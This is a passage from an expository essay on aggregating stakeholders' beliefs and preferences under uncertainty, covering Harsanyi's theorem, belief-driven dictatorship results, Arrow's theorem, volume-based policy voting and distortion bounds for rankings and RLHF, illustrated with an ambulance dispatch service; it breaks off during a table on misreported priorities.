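The coastal and inland districts have different interests, because each counts only its own calls. If they also disagree about how likely a storm is, no objective with a single set of probabilities can both give weight to each district and follow every choice they agree on. Economists have known this since 1979. The result builds on an earlier, more encouraging one about people who agree on the probabilities.

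### Harsanyi's theorem

A person's utility is a number for how good a result is for that person. Someone who maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group of people who all do this with known probabilities, and a social planner who does the same. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, summarises what he proved. If the planner prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

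$$u_0=\sum_i\lambda_i u_i+\gamma$$

The stakeholder weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. The constant γ has no effect on the ranking.

We can see why by plotting each option as a point on a graph, with the coast's expected utility on one axis and the inland district's on the other. Two options at the same point are equally good for each district, so the planner must give them the same score. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two options gives a point halfway between theirs. Since the planner also maximises expected utility, the coin toss must score halfway between the two options. This holds everywhere only if the score changes by a fixed amount for each unit of coastal utility and by a fixed amount for each unit of inland utility. The Pareto principle keeps both amounts from being negative.

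The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. It also rules out giving extra value to an even distribution of expected utility, which Zuber sees as a possible problem for societies that care about fairness.

### Different probabilities lead to a dictator

Suppose each person maximises expected utility with their own probabilities, and society does the same with probabilities $p_0$. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, showed that the Pareto principle then allows positive weights only for people who share society's probabilities. If everyone's probabilities differ, only one person can have a positive weight. That person is a dictator, meaning that society ranks the policies exactly as they do.

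The result requires some diversity of interests. For each person, there must be two outcomes, x and y, that this person values differently and everyone else values equally. For example, x and y could differ only by an extra crew that serves just the coast.

The reasoning takes a few lines, which follow a proof by Danan and colleagues. By Harsanyi's argument, society's score for a policy must be a weighted sum of the individual scores. Comparing policies that differ in only one environment shows that this must also hold within each environment e, apart from a constant c(e) that doesn't depend on the result:

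$$p_0(e)\,u_0(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_i(e)\,u_i(x)+c(e)$$

Adding this up over all environments gives Harsanyi's formula for $u_0$. If we put that formula back into the left-hand side and subtract the same equation for y, we get

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big[p_0(e)-p_i(e)\big]\big[u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big]=0.$$

We can choose x and y so that only the coast cares about the difference between them. Every other term is then zero, so either the coast's weight is zero or society's probability for e equals the coast's. The same argument applies to the inland district. Society cannot adopt two different probabilities for a storm, so at least one district must have zero weight. This is true even if the districts' probabilities are 50 and 51 percent rather than 20 and 80.

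### A plan that both districts support

Suppose the next disruption will be either a storm or a power failure. Under a proposed mutual-aid plan, inland crews move to the coast in a storm, and coastal crews move inland in a power failure. The district that receives crews gains 0.9 percentage points, and the district that sends them loses 1.1. The loss is larger than the gain because crews spend time on the road. The coastal district assigns a probability of 0.8 to a storm, and the inland district assigns a probability of 0.8 to a power failure.

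| | Storm | Power failure | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.5, by the coast's forecast |
| Inland | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.5, by the inland forecast |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2, by any forecast |

Each district thinks it has an 80% chance of gaining 0.9 from the plan and a 20% chance of losing 1.1. Each therefore expects a gain of 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.5 and supports the plan. But whenever one district gains 0.9, the other loses 1.1, so the plan lowers the total by 0.2 whatever happens. The districts agree only because their opposite forecasts cancel out their opposite interests, which Mongin called spurious unanimity.

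Unequal weights do not remove the problem. With weights of 0.7 for the coast and 0.3 for the inland district, this plan could be worthwhile if a storm is likely enough. But a different plan could give the coast +0.2 in a storm and −0.4 in a power failure, and the inland district −0.8 in a storm and +0.6 in a power failure. Each expects to gain by its own forecast, the coast by 0.08 and the inland district by 0.32, yet the weighted total is −0.1 in both environments. Somebody can design such a plan for any two positive weights by choosing suitable gains and losses.

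*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the main argument for overriding this kind of agreement. Two people who trade because their tastes differ are not making a mistake, since tastes cannot be wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore proposes counting an agreement only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The mutual-aid plan fails this test because the coast gains only if the probability of a storm is above 0.55, and the inland district only if it is below 0.45.

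The argument for respecting the agreement is that both districts have consented and the service may have no better forecast than theirs. The loss of 0.2 also assumes that a point on the coast equals a point inland, which neither district has accepted. Whether to respect the agreement therefore depends largely on why unanimity matters. The plan has as much consent as any other, but the agreement is no evidence that everyone will be better off, because the two forecasts cannot both be right. For an ambulance service, such evidence seems to matter more than consent, since the patients who bear the loss took no part in the negotiation.

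All this assumes that 0.8 and 0.2 are probabilities. Suppose both districts consider a storm and a power failure equally likely, but the coast's calls matter four times as much in a storm as in a power failure, and the inland district's calls matter four times as much in a power failure as in a storm. If a district's calls have an importance of 1.6 in the environment where they matter more and 0.4 in the other, multiplying by the probability of 0.5 gives the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In a storm, the coast gains 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 and the inland district loses 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, so the total rises by 1, as it also does in a power failure. The plan is then very good, because each district gets help when it needs it most.

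The service therefore has to separate likelihood from importance before it overrides anyone. Mongin showed in 1998 that aggregation no longer requires a dictator if society's utility for the same result may vary between environments, because society can then add up everyone's expected utilities. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2008) reports that he argued against this solution because it no longer helps once people's beliefs are known. If the coast really believes that storms have a probability of 0.8, adding up the expected utilities treats a questionable forecast as though it were a greater need.

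### Narrower versions of the Pareto principle

Several economists have kept a single social objective by limiting which agreements it must follow. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply the Pareto principle only when the results of the policies depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. They assume that individuals and society maximise expected utility, and use Leonard Savage's framework, in which the states of the world are so finely divided that there are many such events. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. For the mutual-aid plan, equal weights give a storm a probability of 0.5, and the service rejects the plan.

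*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) finds a weakness in this solution. People can give an event the same probability for different reasons, and society may then have to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. Suppose the coast's forecaster has ruled out everything except a flood and a heatwave, and the inland forecaster everything except a flood and a power failure. Each gives a flood a probability of one half. A plan that gives each district 1 point if there is no flood and takes away 0.5 if there is one has an expected gain of 0.25 for both. But together the forecasters know that a flood is coming, so both districts would lose from the plan. A planner who knows their beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle can also work this out.

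Other conditions require an agreement to hold when the forecasts change. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* counts only agreements that hold under beliefs society considers reasonable, and this again leads to separate averages of utilities and probabilities. Alon and Gayer (2016) require everyone to prefer the policy under everyone's forecast. The mutual-aid plan fails this condition because the inland district's expected loss is 0.7 under the coast's forecast. According to Danan and colleagues, Alon and Gayer assume that individuals maximise expected utility, while society is more cautious and judges a policy by its worst case over a set of distributions.

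These conditions sometimes conflict. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) describes a country that must decide whether to build defences to protect its fish stocks against predators that would arrive if the sea warmed by 3 degrees or more. If the sea warmed by less, the defences would reduce the catch. The technology sector expects 2 degrees but supports the project because it would build the defences. The fishing sector supports the project because it expects at least 4 degrees, and would oppose the project if it shared the technology sector's forecast. Danan and colleagues classify this as spurious unanimity. But both sectors would also want the defences if they both expected 4 degrees, so a shared belief can justify the agreement.

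The table shows which agreements count under each condition. Each condition applies in addition to unanimous support. The last column covers the original three stakeholders, who all use the same performance measure.

| Additional condition | Mutual-aid plan | Sea defences | Ambulance policies, one shared measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Everyone gives the relevant events the same probability | No | No | No |
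| One shared forecast could justify the choice for everyone | No | Counts | Counts |
| Everyone prefers it under everyone's forecast | No | No | Counts |
| Everyone values the possible results in the same way | No | No | Counts |

The "same probability" condition has no effect for the ambulance service, because its three stakeholders do not agree on the probability of any environment or pair of environments. The condition requires a much finer list of environments than theirs.

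### When each person has a set of forecasts

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan and colleagues let every person, and society, hold a closed and convex set of distributions. As before, they count only unambiguous preferences, which hold under every distribution in a person's set. Their first theorem assumes that the individual utilities are linearly independent, so that no one's utility is just a combination of the others'. This is the same diversity of interests as before. The Pareto principle then holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum and society's set satisfies

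$$\mathcal{P}_0\subseteq\bigcap_{i:\,\lambda_i>0}\mathcal{P}_i.$$

Society may use only distributions that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. This condition is sufficient because if each person does at least as well under a distribution, any weighted sum of their utilities is at least as high. The theorem shows that no other distribution is safe.

If the coast puts the probability of a storm between 0.4 and 0.9 and the inland district puts it between 0.1 and 0.6, society can use any set of probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, where the two ranges overlap. The mutual-aid plan no longer has unanimous support, because both districts consider a probability of 0.5 possible, and at that probability each loses 0.1. If the coast's range started at 0.7, the ranges would not overlap, and society would have to give one district zero weight. The same would happen with the previous section's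 contamination sets at a doubt of 0.2 if the stakeholders holding them had independent interests.

The second theorem makes a much weaker assumption, which is only that there are two results that everyone ranks in the same order. It also applies the Pareto principle to fewer choices, namely those between policies whose possible results everyone values in the same way, apart from the unit and zero point of the scale. Society's utility must again be a weighted sum, but its set may now contain any mixture of individual forecasts:

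$$\mathcal{P}_0\subseteq\mathrm{conv}\Big(\bigcup_i\mathcal{P}_i\Big)$$

Society can therefore give weight to both districts even if each is certain of a different probability. If one district forecasts a storm with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, society may use 0.5 or the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal weights, it rejects the mutual-aid plan in either case.

### Why the ambulance stakeholders need no dictator

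The three original stakeholders all want crews to reach as many calls as possible across the whole service. Their utilities are identical, so they are not linearly independent, and neither the first theorem nor the results of Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin apply. Only the second theorem applies, and the pooled weights of about (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) meet its condition because they are an average of the three forecasts.

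Pooling even satisfies the full Pareto principle here. If all three stakeholders expect more from one policy than from another, the average of their expectations is also higher for that policy. Nobody is a dictator, since the pooled weights give the ranking B, A, C, which none of the three stakeholders shares.

However, the second theorem doesn't rule out any of the three policies, because each is best under one stakeholder's forecast and stays best if that forecast changes slightly. Danan and colleagues show that any reasonably consistent way of completing the ranking amounts to a Hurwicz rule on expected performance, here with the weight α on the lowest value instead of the highest. The weight can differ between policies. Across all mixtures of the three forecasts, A's expected performance ranges from 46 to 81 and B's from 54.4 to 71.2, while C's is always 60. If α is the same for all policies,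 A is best when α is below about 0.54, B when it is between about 0.54 and 0.67, and C when it is above about 0.67.

The exemption holds only if everyone uses the same measure. Once each district counts its own calls, someone can exploit their different forecasts with a plan like the mutual-aid one. Formally, even a slight difference between two measures can make them independent. But Kurata and Nakamura show that society can still use mixtures of everyone's forecasts if it follows only agreements that would still hold if people exchanged forecasts. This result includes agreements between people whose interests differ slightly. Society can therefore keep pooling when measures differ slightly, but it has reason to check for bets between forecasts.

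### Cautious stakeholders with the same beliefs

Caution causes a separate conflict, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Policy C from the previous section moves crews to the coast in a storm and inland in a power failure. We can compare it with a new policy F, which reaches 55 percent of calls in both districts in every environment.

| Policy and district | Normal day | Storm | Power failure | Worst |
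|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, coast | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| C, inland | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| C, average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| F, both districts | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

If both districts use maximin, they have the same ambiguity set, which contains every distribution, and both prefer F. But C reaches more calls in total in every environment. A service that weights the districts equally and always prefers a policy with a higher total in every environment must choose C, against the wishes of both.

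Even slight caution can lead both districts to prefer a policy with a worse total in every environment. Suppose they share a forecast of one third for each environment and use the contamination criterion with ε = 0.1. Each scores C at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58. If F reached 59 percent everywhere, both would prefer F, although C would still have the better total in every environment.

Gajdos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that interests are diverse and that individuals and society all maximise expected utility over results that do not depend on the environment. They also require a weak form of the sure-thing principle: if replacing one result with another in some environment improves one policy, the same replacement cannot worsen another policy that has different results elsewhere. Under these conditions, the Pareto principle forces society to use a weighted sum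 of individual scores, and any two people with positive weights must be neutral towards uncertainty. Society can therefore follow a cautious person only by giving everyone else zero weight. Limiting the Pareto principle to people with the same beliefs does not help, because the conflict arises even when beliefs are the same.

They also describe some ways out:

- If everyone has the same preferences over results without uncertainty, society can add up the cautious scores. This covers the three original ambulance stakeholders.
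- Society can give up the weak sure-thing principle and still add up the scores, but then it may reject a policy that is better in every environment.
- Society can judge each policy by its lowest individual score. This respects the Pareto principle, though Gajdos and colleagues say it is unclear which other conditions the rule meets.

For the two districts, choosing between the sum of the worst cases and the worst case of the sum therefore means choosing between unanimity and dominance. The sum of the worst cases is 55 for F and 40 for C, so it ranks F first, as both districts do. The worst case of the sum is 55 for F and 60 for C, so it ranks C first, and C has the better total in every environment. These theorems cover every conceivable policy, but a service with a short list may never face the conflict. Among A, B and C, for example, the sum of the worst cases selects B, and neither A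 nor C has a better total than B in every environment.

Danan and colleagues call agreements like the one on F spurious hedging. Each district sees F as protection against different environments, although the total under C needs no protection. Their fishing example shows how fragile such an agreement is. If both sectors consider any warming from 2 to 4 degrees possible and prepare for the worst, the fishing sector wants the defences, but it would no longer want them if a treaty let its boats use a neighbour's safe waters. Danan and colleagues propose ignoring preferences that depend on caution. The coast prefers F because of what might happen in a power failure, but it would expect more from C if the three environments were equally likely. Its preference therefore does not hold under every distribution in its set, and society is free to choose C.

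Zuber extends the impossibility to a much larger family of preferences, which includes most popular models of caution. Individuals and society must each rank all policies consistently, evaluate known risks by expected utility, and prefer one policy to another if it is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. Given diverse interests and a strong Pareto principle, society's preferences can belong to this family only if all individuals maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. The last condition on preferences excludes pure maximin, which ignores improvements outside the worst environment, but Gajdos and colleagues' theorem covers that case. Zuber's theorem covers contamination if the forecast gives every environment positive probability and the worst case does not make up the whole score.

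### Graded plausibility and withheld judgements

The credibility weights described earlier are one way to treat some forecasts as more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, uses penalties instead. Each person i gives every distribution p a penalty $c_i(p)$, which is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The person considers policy π at least as good as π′ if, for every p,

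$$\mathbb{E}_p[u_i(\pi)]+c_i(p)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[u_i(\pi')].$$

An implausible distribution can therefore block a preference only if π falls short by more than the penalty. With diverse interests, the Pareto principle again leads to a weighted sum of utilities, and society's own penalty must satisfy

$$c_0(p)\ \ge\ \max_i\,\lambda_i\,c_i(p).$$

Suppose the coastal district considers a storm probability of 0.50 most plausible, the inland district considers 0.51 most plausible, and both give every other value a small penalty. If both districts have positive weights, the right-hand side is above zero for every distribution. But society must have at least one most plausible distribution, with a penalty of zero, so one district's weight must be zero. Both can have positive weights only if they share a most plausible distribution, however much their views otherwise overlap.

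For graded penalties, the proof requires utilities with no upper or lower limit, so that the stakes can grow until they outweigh any small penalty. A percentage of calls must be between 0 and 100, so the theorem does not directly cover the ambulance service. Nakamura also leaves open whether a reasonable weaker Pareto principle would make it possible to combine such preferences again. The restriction to shared tastes does not carry over straightforwardly, because a person's penalties depend on the scale of their utility.

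Kurata and Nakamura's principle applies to people who hold sets of forecasts and sometimes reserve judgement. It says that if nobody considers one policy at least as good as another, society should not either. With diverse interests, this is even more restrictive than the Pareto principle. Suppose a reform gives Ann 30 in the first environment and −70 in the second, and gives Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them zero. Both put the first environment's probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann does not consider the status quo at least as good as the reform, because at a probability of 0.8 she expects 10 from the reform. Neither does Bob, because he expects 10 at a probability of 0.2. Yet their total under the reform is −40 in both environments, so a society that weights them equally considers the status quo better under every distribution, which violates the principle.

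Kurata and Nakamura prove that the principle allows positive weights for several people only if they all hold the same single distribution. Otherwise one person's utility becomes society's, even when everyone holds the same set of distributions. This is no longer necessary if the principle covers only policies whose results everyone values alike. That narrower principle is the condition on merged sets from the previous section, which both averaging and the hull satisfy.

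The same principle causes no such trouble when people agree on the probabilities and are unsure only of their own utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) gives each person a set of utility functions, and the person prefers an option only if all of them support it. The paper's only assumption about the group is that there are two outcomes that everyone's utility functions all rank in the same order. The principle then requires that for every way of picking one utility function from each person, society's set contains some weighted sum of the picks. If one stakeholder might count a storm call as one or three ordinary calls, and another as two or four, society must keep a utility function that values it between two and three (for the picks of three and two), as well as one for each of the other three combinations.

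A weighted sum of utility functions works when people share probabilities, and the same reasoning explains why dictators arise when they don't. If everyone prefers one option to another, that option has the higher expected utility for each person. With shared probabilities, the expected value of the weighted sum is also higher for that option, so society can use the sum as its own utility function. When probabilities differ, each person's expected utility combines a different forecast with a different utility function, and in general no single forecast and utility function can reproduce the weighted sum of those expected utilities.

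## Voting over policies and misreported priorities

Every weighted sum so far has assumed that a point in one stakeholder's score is worth a known number of points in another's, and that stakeholders report their priorities honestly. If the scores can't be compared this way, the ambulance service can still hold a vote, but a vote doesn't solve the problem of misreported priorities.

### Scores without a common scale

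Suppose all three stakeholders use the contamination criterion with ε = 0.3, so that 70 percent of each score comes from the stakeholder's own weighted average and 30 percent from the policy's worst environment.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder | 68.7 | 64.84 | 60 |
| Second stakeholder | 51.9 | 63.16 | 60 |
| Third stakeholder | 44.2 | 53.08 | 60 |
| Average | 54.93 | 60.36 | 60 |
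| Average if the third stakeholder's scores double | 69.67 | 78.05 | 80 |

B wins narrowly, but C wins if we double the third stakeholder's scores, or even raise them by 16 percent. Doubling the scores doesn't change that stakeholder's ranking, which is still C first, B second and A last. It has the same effect as doubling the stakeholder's weight.

This mistake is easy to avoid when all three count the percentage of calls reached, but calls and money have no natural exchange rate. The same difficulty arises when an analyst infers people's rewards from their behaviour. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number doesn't change their best policy, so their behaviour can't reveal the scale of their rewards.

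### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

A ranking has no scale, so doubling cannot affect it. The first stakeholder ranks the policies A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, and two prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons by majority. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, also selects B, with 4 points against 3 for C and 2 for A.

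Majority votes between pairs of policies do not always produce an overall winner. Suppose the third stakeholder used a plain average with the weights (0.39, 0, 0.61). A would score 59.5, B 59.4 and C 60, so this stakeholder would rank them C, A, B. A would then beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each by two votes to one. The Borda count would give each policy 3 points. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, trace this paradox to Condorcet in 1785.

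Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no other rule fully escapes such trouble. Suppose there are at least two voters and three options, and a rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. Arrow's theorem says that the rule cannot also meet all of these conditions:

- The collective ranking respects the Pareto principle.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two (independence).
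- No voter is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting meets the three conditions but can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. For example, B loses its lead over C when the third stakeholder's ranking changes from C, B, A to C, A, B, even though no stakeholder has changed how they rank B against C.

The theorem's conclusion need not hold if some rankings never occur. Policies A, B and C run from least to most cautious. If an odd number of stakeholders vote and none ranks B last, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. None of the original three stakeholders ranks B last.

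### Ranking policies by volume

A realistic dispatch problem has far too many policies for anyone to list and rank. Alamdari and colleagues found a way to apply voting rules anyway. They assume all stakeholders face the same Markov decision process, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and differ only in their rewards.

They first describe each policy by its occupancy, which is how often it leads to each combination of state and action. These frequencies cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and each state must be entered as often as it is left. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancies form a polytope. A stakeholder's score for a policy is the sum, over all combinations, of frequency times reward.

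The next step replaces a policy's place on a list with a share of volume. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the polytope and $J_i(\pi)$ stakeholder i's score for policy π. The rank of π is

$$F_i(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x\in\mathcal{O} : \text{stakeholder } i\text{'s score for } x \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

This is the probability that the stakeholder considers a policy drawn at random from the polytope no better than π. Doubling the rewards doesn't change this probability.

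We can calculate this for the ambulance service if it draws A, B or C at random each day. A policy is then a set of three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C. With plain averages, the first stakeholder gives C 60, B 71.2 and A 81. The mixtures that tie with B lie on a line from corner B to the opposite side. The mixtures worth less to this stakeholder than B make up (71.2 − 60) / (81 − 60) = 0.53 of the triangle.

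| Rank by volume | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Second stakeholder | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Third stakeholder | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2.13 | 1.25 |

The total is the volume form of the Borda count, and B has the highest total of the three. C gets only 0.25 from the second stakeholder because that person scores it barely above A. Preferences between mixtures therefore show how strongly a person feels about one policy relative to another, but not how strongly they feel compared with anyone else. Like regret, the ranks also depend on which policies are available, because a new policy changes the shape of the polytope.

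Alamdari and colleagues adapt four ideas from voting and fair division to these ranks.

The **proportional veto core** is the set of policies that no group blocks, on the principle that x percent of the stakeholders can veto x percent of the policies. A group blocks a policy if all its members prefer a set of alternatives whose share of the volume exceeds one minus the group's share of the stakeholders. One stakeholder out of three can therefore block a policy only if they prefer more than two thirds of the volume to it. The first stakeholder blocks C because they prefer every other mixture. Nobody blocks B, because the first stakeholder prefers only 47 percent of the triangle to it, the third prefers 40 percent and the second prefers nothing, and no mixture is better than B for two of them at once. To find a policy in the core, the algorithm lets each of the n stakeholders in turn remove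 slightly less than 1/n of the volume, starting with the policies they like least, so some policies always remain.

A policy is q-quantile fair if every stakeholder gives it a rank of at least q. However many stakeholders there are, some policy reaches q = 1/e, or about 0.37. The polytope's centre of mass is one such policy. For each stakeholder, the policies that tie with the centre lie on a flat cut through it, and by Branko Grünbaum's inequality, any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Because the centre doesn't depend on stakeholders' preferences, the algorithm instead searches for the highest possible q, testing each value with a linear program. In the triangle, the highest value is 0.56, which the service reaches by using B on about 97 percent of days and A on the rest.

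Under **approval voting**, each stakeholder approves every policy with a rank of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 1, stakeholders approve only their favourite policies. Finding the winner is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large problems, and even finding a good approximation is hard in general. To prove this, Alamdari and colleagues construct a network of stakeholders and create a state for each link, in which the two linked stakeholders want different actions. A policy can be ideal only for a group with no links inside it, and finding the largest such group is known to be hard. They also prove hardness for α above 7/8. For α up to 1/e, there is always a policy that everyone approves.

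Under **Borda count**, the policy with the highest total rank wins. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding this policy is also hard, but leave the question open. A q-quantile fair policy always gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score.

They compared the rules in simulations of an inspector who looks after five warehouses and can visit only one at a time. They multiplied the penalties in each stakeholder's reward by a random factor, and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everybody does equally well. When five stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the policy that maximised the sum of rewards, 0.29 for the one that maximised the lowest reward, and about 0.02 under Borda or the highest quantile. When ten stakeholders cared about random sets of warehouses, it was 0.20 for the sum, 0.21 for the lowest reward,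 0.10 for Borda and 0.06 for the highest quantile.

The random factors put the first two rules at a disadvantage by design, and the index used results rescaled from 0 to 1 for each person. The experiment is good evidence against adding up scores whose scales are arbitrary, but it provides little evidence about an ambulance service whose stakeholders all measure results by counting calls.

### When each score is a worst case

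Alamdari and colleagues' method relies on scores that are linear in the occupancy, which the lowest expected performance over an ambiguity set is not. This makes no difference when the list of policies is short, because each stakeholder can rank A, B and C by lowest expected performance as easily as by average performance.

On the full polytope, whether the 1/e guarantee still holds depends on how the environments differ. It holds if they differ only in their rewards, for instance because a late ambulance does more harm in a storm. The score is linear under a stakeholder's worst distribution for the centre of the polytope, so policies making up at least 1/e of the volume score no higher than the centre under it. A policy's cautious score is at most its score under any distribution in the set, so none of these policies beats the centre on the cautious score either.

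Usually, however, a storm also blocks roads and lengthens journeys, which changes the transition probabilities. The same dispatch policy then has a different occupancy in each environment, so there is no single polytope to measure. An analyst could rank a policy by drawing others at random and counting how many do worse, but the rank would depend on the sampling method.

The triangle avoids this difficulty because it contains mixtures of finished policies, and a mixture's expected performance in each environment is the weighted average of its parts' expected performance there. With the cautious scores at ε = 0.3, the second stakeholder's rank for C rises from 0.25 to 0.72 because caution counts against A. The order of the three policies stays the same, with B still ahead of C by 2.12 to 1.72.

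### The welfare that rankings lose

If the stakeholders do have comparable scores but report only rankings, the service may choose a policy with a low total. Distortion measures how bad this can get:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{scores that fit the rankings}}\ \frac{\text{highest total score of any policy}}{\text{total score of the chosen policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains that the scores need a common scale before this ratio is useful, because stretching one person's scores doesn't change their ranking. The standard solution is to make each person's scores add up to 1.

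Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) that the worst case always has a simple form, in which each person values some number of their top options equally and the rest at zero. This lets us check the ambulance vote by hand. B does worst when the first stakeholder values only A, the third values only C, and the second values all three equally. The totals are then 4/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 4/3 for C, so the distortion of B is 4. The same calculation gives 5.5 for both A and C, so B is the safest choice if the rankings are all we know. B also has the highest total under the original scores, so the vote loses nothing in this case.

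Over all possible rankings of three options, the best rule that awards points by position has a distortion of 5.5. Ebadian and colleagues find that a lottery does much better. It awards 0.776 points for a first place, 0.189 for a second and 0.035 for a third, then draws an option with probability proportional to its points. Its distortion is 1.87, and no rule can get below 1.835. For our three stakeholders, the probabilities would be 28.2 percent for A, 38.5 percent for B and 33.3 percent for C. A public service might find it hard to defend a draw that could select A, which two of the three people rank last. The lowest possible distortion grows with the square of the number of options for rules without a lottery, and with the square root of that number for rules that use a lottery.

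A second model, which needs no normalisation, treats voters and options as points in a space and measures how poorly an option suits a voter by the distance between them. Suppose two voters disagree about options a and b, which are one unit apart. The voter who prefers a may be exactly at a, and the other halfway between the options. The average distance is then 1/4 to a and 3/4 to b. The rankings would be the same if the voter who prefers b were at b and the other were halfway, so whichever option a rule picks from the rankings may have three times the average distance of the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected average distance of 1/2, which is only twice the minimum.

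For rules without a lottery, 3 is also the best possible result in larger elections. For lotteries, Cai and colleagues have proved a bound of 2.1248, slightly better than Shah's 2.1441, and no rule can go below 2.11264. The best possible figure for a lottery rule is 3 if it is given only the share of voters who prefer each option in a pair, and 4 if it is given only which option has the majority, according to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026). These low figures depend on the assumption that preferences behave like distances, so a stakeholder who is close to A cannot find a policy near A disastrous. That assumption may be false for ambulances.

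Asking voters for a few numerical values can also reduce distortion sharply. Shah reports that under rules that ask each voter to rank m options and give exact values for k of them, distortion grows roughly as m^(1/k), provided k is fixed and there are at least as many voters as options. A service that can get even two reliable scores from each stakeholder should therefore collect them along with the rankings.

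### Pairwise comparisons and groups

Developers of language models often collect less than a ranking. They ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on the replies. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses the better one more often when the difference is larger. A parameter β sets how reliable the choices are. When β is high, people almost always choose the answer they prefer, so their choices reveal little about how much they prefer it. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

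$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.1 at β = 4.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise votes. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward function to everybody's choices, which amounts to a Borda count in this setting. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one.

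A policy can do well on average and still do badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the optimal bound to every group on a list fixed in advance. A developer can train on each group separately if the groups don't overlap, but a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one lottery. The paper's method keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is higher when the smallest group is a small share of the population.

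The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The method's average distortion for the worst group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. With β = 4, the average distortion was 1.09 for the method and 1.27 for Nash learning. The researchers had chosen the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the gain may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at the ratings.

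The guarantee compares each group with its own best lottery. This aim differs from training for the worst-off group. The guarantee is possible because the system can treat users differently, whereas an ambulance service with one dispatch policy cannot offer A to the first stakeholder and C to the third.

### A false report that pays

Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and no one can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever the true rankings are. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the rule must either always pick one fixed person's favourite or only ever choose between two fixed options. The theorem applies to the ambulance service because each of the six possible rankings of A, B and C fits some set of environment weights.

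Stakeholders still have an incentive to misreport their priorities when we use scores instead of rankings. To show this, we return to the averaged contamination scores at ε = 0.3 and let the third stakeholder exaggerate their priorities.

| Third stakeholder's reported weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the honest report | 54.93 | 60.36 | 60 | B |
| (0, 0.14, 0.86) | 53.86 | 59.99 | 60 | C |
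| (0, 0, 1) | 53.53 | 59.33 | 60 | C |

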